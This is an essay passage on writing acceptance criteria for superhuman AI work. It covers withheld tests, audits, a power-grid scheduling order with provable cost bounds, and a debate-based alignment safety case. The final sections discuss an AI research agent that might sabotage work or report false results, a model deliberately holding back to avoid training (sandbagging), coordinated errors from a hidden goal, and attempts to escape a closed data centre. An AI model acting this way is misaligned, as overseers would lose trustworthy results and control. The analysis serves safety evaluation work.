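But withheld tests can be unfair. In July 2026, OpenAI pointed out that coding benchmark tests are sometimes too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. A supplier could meet the stated requirement and still fail because it made a different, equally good choice. A buyer who regretted the purchase could also use a secret test as an excuse to refuse good work. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants publishers of benchmark scores to disclose any hidden requirements their tests assume, along with the results of audits and checks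 for leaks. A buyer could disclose the same things without revealing the test cases.

The simplest compromise is to publish the requirement and withhold the test cases. This works best when the buyer can publish the rule for choosing cases and apply it only after delivery, as with the coin tosses for checking a table. In the tiling order, the buyer could have stated that the test would use 200 grid sizes drawn at random between 1 and 10,000. The supplier would have known everything about the test except which sizes would be drawn, and a program that worked only for perfect squares would have had almost no chance of passing.

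Buyers can't draw some test cases, such as medical scans, at random on demand. Instead, the buyer can leave these cases with a third party before the work starts, so that the buyer can't switch to harder ones later. The supplier sees the cases after the verdict and can challenge any that seem unfair. The buyer will then need new cases for the next delivery, because the supplier has seen the old ones.

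In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a version of this compromise for scientific problems such as designing the virus shells that carry gene therapies. They tell the AI system what counts as success but withhold the test data and the detailed scoring formulas. If a check finds that answers have leaked, they disqualify the run instead of deducting points. A separate judge reviews the record of the system's actions without knowing which system it was or whether the result was right.

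These rules protect the test, but it may still measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test often has to use a substitute, such as a laboratory measurement in place of the eventual benefit to patients. A good review of the process doesn't solve this problem, because a careful investigation can still reach a false conclusion.

Another safeguard is to have a separate party run the tests, and preferably write them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LABFACTORY*, had Claude Opus 5 build programs for scientific tasks, such as finding a particular signal in DNA. A separate computer ran each finished program on new inputs and kept the correct answers out of its reach. A program passed only if its score v beat a reference value b on every one of its J subtests:

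v₁ > b₁, v₂ > b₂, …, v_J > b_J

As with the blockers, a good result on one subtest could not make up for a bad one on another.

Wu and colleagues also guard against degenerate outputs, answers that earn points without doing the task. A program has to answer at least half the cases and give at least two different answers, so one that always outputs "yes" fails. Georgiev and colleagues took a similar precaution when searching for polygons with certain equal distances between corners. Their score penalised very short sides, because corners that almost coincide can make distances look equal.

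Such guards catch only the tricks someone has thought of. Wu and colleagues state that theirs are "neither semantic-validity certificates nor proofs of data disjointness". Answers can be varied and still make no sense, and the public data that Claude used to build a program may have included some of the test cases. One program, which predicts whether two proteins interact, scored 0.987, compared with 0.70 for the reference and 0.5 for guessing. The checks can't show whether any of its lead over the reference came from test cases in the public data.

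Wu and colleagues chose the ten programs they describe because those programs had passed, so the results don't show how often the method works. The method also needs an answer key, which superhuman tasks usually lack.

The last compromise is to check again after acceptance. Google Cloud advises testing the winning program on data held back until the search is over. Because acceptance is usually final, the contract has to reserve the right to retest and to reverse the decision. An audit can be much more thorough than the original test because it needs only a sample. Suppose 3% of 5,000 accepted results exploit a flaw in the test. If experts examine 100 at random and can recognise the exploit, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The buyer can then correct the test and run it again on all 5,000. The auditors shouldn't rely on the original test, which was Perkin-Elmer's mistake with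 the Hubble mirror.

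## What would a full set of criteria look like?

A contract for superhuman work has to turn these methods into specific checks, with pass marks and consequences. Two invented examples show how far this is possible. In the first, a grid operator wants an AI system to schedule its generators. In the second, an AI company wants an argument that a training method will keep its next model safe. The figures in both tables are illustrative.

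### An order for a power grid

Each morning the operator forecasts the next day's demand, wind and sunshine. It then decides which of its 400 generators to run in each hour, and how much each should produce. That means 9,600 on-or-off choices, and the number of possible combinations has 2,890 digits. Engineers call this problem unit commitment. Grid operators already use conventional software for it, but the software simplifies how power flows and usually stops before it finds the best plan. No human team could produce the plans this operator wants, which must respect the full physics of alternating current, including voltages, and be ready within two hours of the forecast.

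| Requirement | Evidence to be delivered | Method of verification | Pass mark | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan arrives in time | The plan, in an agreed format | Inspection of the time stamp | By 14:00 | Duty engineer | Operator uses the conventional plan and pays nothing for the day |
| The plan is physically possible | Output, voltages and power flows for every hour | Simulation with a program the supplier did not write | No equipment beyond its limits; supply matches demand to within 0.01% at every connection point | Duty engineer | As above; five failures in a month suspend the contract |
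| The grid survives any single equipment failure | Predicted flows after each failure | The same simulator removes each of 400 generators and 6,000 lines and transformers in turn, for every hour | No customer loses supply in any of 153,600 cases | Duty engineer | One corrected plan allowed by 15:00, then the conventional plan |
| The cost is close to the lowest possible | The plan's cost, a lower bound and a certificate for the bound | A separate program checks the certificate | At most 1% above the bound | Outside auditor | Operator may use the plan if it beats the conventional one, at half the fee |
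| The system works in daily routine | 90 days of plans that nobody follows, then two live tests | Comparison with actual demand and with the conventional plans | A usable plan every day; frequency within set limits in the live tests | Head of the control room | Supplier corrects the fault and the 90 days start again |
| Dangers that no test covers | A list of the assumptions that all the simulations share | None | None | The operator's board, in writing | Staff override the plan; an inquiry decides whether to add a requirement |

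The first four rows apply to every plan, so less depends on the trial in the fifth. Ninety days without a failure can't rule out a system that fails about one day in 30. That risk is tolerable because the operator will check each plan before using it, and if a plan fails, the operator only has to use conventional scheduling for a day. The operator should supply the simulator's data itself. If the supplier provided the line limits, a wrong limit could end up in both the plan and the check.

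The single-failure requirement follows long-standing practice. NERC's *TPL-004-1*, a superseded North American standard for planning transmission networks, counts the loss of a generator, a transmission circuit or a transformer as a single failure. Its criteria cover whether the system stays stable and within its limits, whether customers lose supply, and whether outages spread.

### How to compute a bound on cost

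The fourth row relies on a proved limit, like the one for the shipping containers. If the bound is $10.00 million and the plan costs $10.08 million, the plan exceeds the best possible by at most

(10.08 − 10.00) / 10.00 = 0.8%

whatever humans could have done. If the supplier could prove a bound of only $9.90 million, the same plan would be 1.8% above it and would fail. The supplier therefore has to find both a cheap plan and a high bound.

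A grid with three generators is enough to show where such a bound comes from. It needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour.

| Generator | Cost of running at all | Cost per MWh | Most it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $20 | 60 MWh |
| B | $600 | $30 | 60 MWh |
| C | $100 | $50 | 60 MWh |

Imagine paying every generator $40 per MWh. At full output, A would earn $2,400 and spend $1,600, a profit of $800. B could at best break even, and C would lose money by running. The three together can therefore never make more than $800. Any plan that meets the demand brings in 100 × $40 = $4,000, so it must cost at least $3,200. In general, for any price p and demand D,

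cost of any plan ≥ pD − (the sum of the largest profits each generator could make at price p)

A price of $30 gives a bound of $2,800, and a price of $50 gives $3,000. A badly chosen price makes the bound lower but never false, so the operator doesn't have to trust the AI system that chose it. The operator only has to work out each generator's largest profit separately. A real grid needs a price for each hour, and prices for limits such as the capacity of a line. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the rule for any requirement written as an equation or an inequality. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2022), utilities widely used such methods in the 1990s and 2000s, and one advantage was that the utilities knew the gap between their plan and the bound.

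The cheapest plan for the three generators runs A at 60 MWh and B at 40, and costs $3,400, so the bound is $200 too low. Splitting the problem into plans with B on and plans with B off raises the bound to $3,400. If B is on, the operator pays its full $600, and the total is at least $3,400. If B is off, A and C must meet the demand, which costs at least $3,667 even if the calculation lets C be two-thirds on.

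A large grid may need a great many such splits, and software can get them wrong, so the table requires a certificate. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that, on a different kind of problem, detailed proof records exposed nine cases where the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported that it had found the best answer. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can record its splits in a file for a separate program to check. If the supplier's AI agents rewrite the problem to solve it faster, the operator also needs proof that the old and new versions match. The certificates in *RPX* (2026) are meant to provide this proof.

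Neural networks can supply both the plan and the prices. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses them for a simpler problem, deciding how much each generator produces without any on-or-off choices. Such networks can be within 1% of the best cost on average and more than 100% above it in the worst case. When the gap between the plan's cost and the bound is too wide, a conventional solver takes over. On a model of the European grid with 9,241 connection points, this method guaranteed that every answer was within 1% of the best and was up to 925 times as fast as the conventional solver alone. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (Fusco, Lodi and Marla, 2026) certifies plans that include on-or-off choices, but only on test grids with up to 118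 connection points.

Comparing the AI system's plan with the conventional one would be simpler, but it would tell the operator only which plan to use today, not how much money both plans waste. *Learning to Fix* (2026) points out that a conventional solver also stops at a nearly optimal plan, so a learned method can beat its benchmark.

### A competition without known best answers

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, sponsored a large test of this kind of work, the Grid Optimization Competition, which awarded $9.24 million over three challenges, according to *Supporting ARPA-E Power Grid Optimization (Final Report)*. The third challenge combined unit commitment with the full physics of alternating current. ARPA-E's rules (2022) gave each program five minutes for a real-time plan, two hours for a day-ahead plan and four hours for a week-ahead plan.

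*GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers scored the entrants' programs. They ran every program on the same type of computer, on more than 660 test problems with between 73 and 23,643 connection points. Their own software then checked each plan and calculated its value. A missing or infeasible plan scored zero. The organisers could rank the entrants this way even though nobody knew the best possible plan for any of the problems.

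The teams' ranking still depended on the scoring rule. YongOptimization found the best plan on 331 problems and GOT-BSI-OPF on 47. But GOT-BSI-OPF had the highest total value, $1,120 billion to YongOptimization's $1,103 billion, probably because it did better on some very large problems. A grid operator who fears a few terrible days more than many slightly expensive ones should prefer GOT-BSI-OPF.

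The competition's definition of a feasible plan was also looser than an operator could accept. Entrants could break some rules, including the requirement that supply match demand, and lose points for it. The penalties for imbalance were usually well under 1% of a plan's value, but a real grid has to balance. The table therefore requires balance, however low a plan's cost.

Holzer and colleagues estimated how much better the plans could have been by comparing the best plan for each problem with an idealised market that ignores the network. They call this a crude approximation, and it is a true bound only under certain conditions, for instance if no generator offers to pay to run. The gap was usually less than 10% of the total value, and often less than 1%. As a share of the cost of generation, it was typically between 10% and 1,000%.

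Both figures are correct because electricity is worth far more to customers than it costs to produce. Suppose a day's supply is worth $1,000 million and costs $10 million. A plan that wastes $1 million loses 0.1% of the net value but adds 10% to the cost, so a supplier would much rather have a pass mark of "within 1%" apply to net value. The wording matters slightly even when the pass mark applies to cost. Energy Exemplar's *Performance MIP Relative Gap*, a page from a software manual, divides the gap by the plan's cost instead of the bound. With a bound of $10 million, a plan costing $10.1005 million has a gap of 0.995% by that formula and passes, but it has a gap of 1.005% by the formula used earlier and fails.

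The competition also gives the operator reason to doubt its pass mark. A bound from a simplified model is valid if the model allows every plan that the real grid allows, but it may be too low to be useful. If the wires lose 2% of the power, a bound that ignores those losses will be roughly 2% too low, and even a perfect plan will fail a 1% pass mark. The operator should compute bounds for a few dozen past days before it writes that mark into the contract.

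### Running without control

Nobody can see how generators would respond to the AI system's plans while the conventional software still runs the grid, so the table adds live tests. The Texas grid operator ERCOT also used live tests in 2025, when it introduced new software to choose energy and reserves together every five minutes. According to ERCOT's *RTC+B Market trials begin May 5, 2025* (2025), power companies would send bids to the new system in July and August but not follow its instructions. In September and October, the system would control the whole grid for a few hours at a time.

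ERCOT's first live test of real-time co-optimization took place on 11 September and lasted two hours. Mereness (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* that staff would use "analysis and engineering judgement" to decide whether such a test had controlled the grid's frequency. Relying on staff judgement may have been enough because ERCOT was both the buyer and the judge. A contract with an outside supplier should state beforehand how far the frequency may stray, and for how long.

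The second test found no new problems, and the system went live on 5 December. Within days, ERCOT's staff had found a price error of about $1 per MWh and five breaches of the market's rules, according to Mereness's December update (2025). The grid stayed stable. ERCOT could repair the faults that remained, but seven months of trials had not removed them all, so the operator in the invented order should keep its conventional software ready well after the 90 days.

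### Dangers that no test covers

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first event of its kind and attributes it to many interacting factors, including poor voltage control. Scheduling contributed. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, notes that a generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it, which left fewer scheduled generators controlling voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025.

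A better schedule might not have been enough. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that some of the power stations contracted to control voltage appear to have done less than they should have. Standard measures against grid oscillations also made the high voltage worse. A simulator that assumes every power station does what its owner promised can't reveal the first problem, however many cases it runs.

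After such an event, an operator can move part of the last row into the tested rows, for example by requiring a minimum number of voltage-controlling generators in each region. It shouldn't wait for a blackout to do so, since UKERC considers that the conditions in Spain "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". The operator's engineers can challenge specific items on the supplier's list of shared assumptions before the board accepts what remains.

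### An order for a safety argument

The AI company's order is much harder to specify. The company wants an AI system to deliver an argument that a training method will keep a more capable model safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument in enough detail to fill in a table. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

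In the proposal, the company trains the agent through debate, and a model that imitates human judges rewards the winner. The designers hope that honesty will be the best way to win. The agent then works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in questions, and the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Training by debate continues throughout.

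| Requirement | Evidence to be delivered | Method of verification | Pass mark | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers win the debate when both sides play well | A mathematical proof | A proof checker, and experts who read the statement and assumptions | The checker accepts every step | Outside mathematicians | Company refuses the argument |
| The judges are right about the small claims they rule on | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Comparison of rulings with the answers | Judgement: nobody knows which error rate is low enough | Independent panel | Company excludes subjects on which judges do badly |
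| The model plays as well as it can and holds nothing back | Reward has levelled off; nothing on holding back | Empty | Empty | Empty | Company assumes no error rate |
| Small errors by the judges don't change the conclusion | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | System gives no answer |
| The model stays honest in use | Records of continued training | Inspection, and audits of random actions | Retraining every 10,000 actions; judgement on which actions count as errors | Safety staff outside the project | Company stops and resets the system |
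| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Design of the data centre, and an analysis of the worst the model could do there | Outside experts try to break out | No escape in 1,000 hours; judgement on how many bad actions a disaster needs | Company's board | Company restricts the system further |
| Dangers that no test covers | A list of known doubts | None | None | Company's board, in writing | Company shuts the system down and investigates |

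The top row is the easiest to fill because it concerns an idealised game. A proof about that game would not show that ordinary training leads a real model to play it well, and Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training would do so.

The third row has the most serious gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies, such as counterarguments it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces them. Its reward would then level off, just as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, such as freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent to see whether the frozen one starts to lose. But they say they don't yet know how to get reliable evidence on this.

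The gap in the fourth row is less dangerous. Under the proposed protocol, the system gives no answer to a question whose answer would change with small errors, so the company would lose useful answers but not receive false ones. Nobody knows how many research questions the system would still answer under this rule.

Whether the error limit in the sixth row is strict enough depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between rounds of retraining and at most 0.1% are errors, that allows ten errors per round. Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the model coordinates its errors to do as much harm as possible. Ten errors are tolerable if a disaster takes at least 50 bad actions, but not if it takes only one. The limit must also hold in every round, because an average of 0.1% over 100 rounds would allow 1,000 errors, and a model with a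 hidden goal could make them all in one round.

### What the company could decide

The company should not rely on this argument for giving the new model open access to its systems, or for any decision it can't reverse. The argument needs all of its main claims, so it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. Even a perfect proof of the claim in the first row, for example, would not make the claim in the third row more certain. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch.

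The company could narrow the order instead. The proof and the trial debates are useful on their own. The company could accept the proof on the criteria in the table, and it could accept the debate results as measurements without deciding whether the error rate is low enough. It could also order a test for whether a model is holding back, and try it on models that its staff have trained to hold back. For example, the test might pass if it identified at least 19 of 20 such models and raised at most one false alarm among 20 ordinary ones. A test that passed would be useful, though a model that had learned to hold back by itself might be harder to catch.

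The last option is to accept the system for limited use in the closed data centre. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues argue that the errors are too few to cause a disaster, but without evidence on whether the system is holding back, the company has no error rate to put into that calculation. It would therefore have to be stricter than the sketch, treating every paper as possibly wrong and using only results it can confirm separately, such as a proof that a computer can check or an experiment that its own staff can safely repeat. That excludes most of the conceptual research that Carlsmith and Bowkis's team disagree about.

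Any such acceptance should also expire. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after development, whereas other industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The company could list the events that reopen its decision, such as new tools for the agent or a successful escape from the data centre. The list has to include a more capable model, because parts of the argument assume the system is not extremely superhuman.
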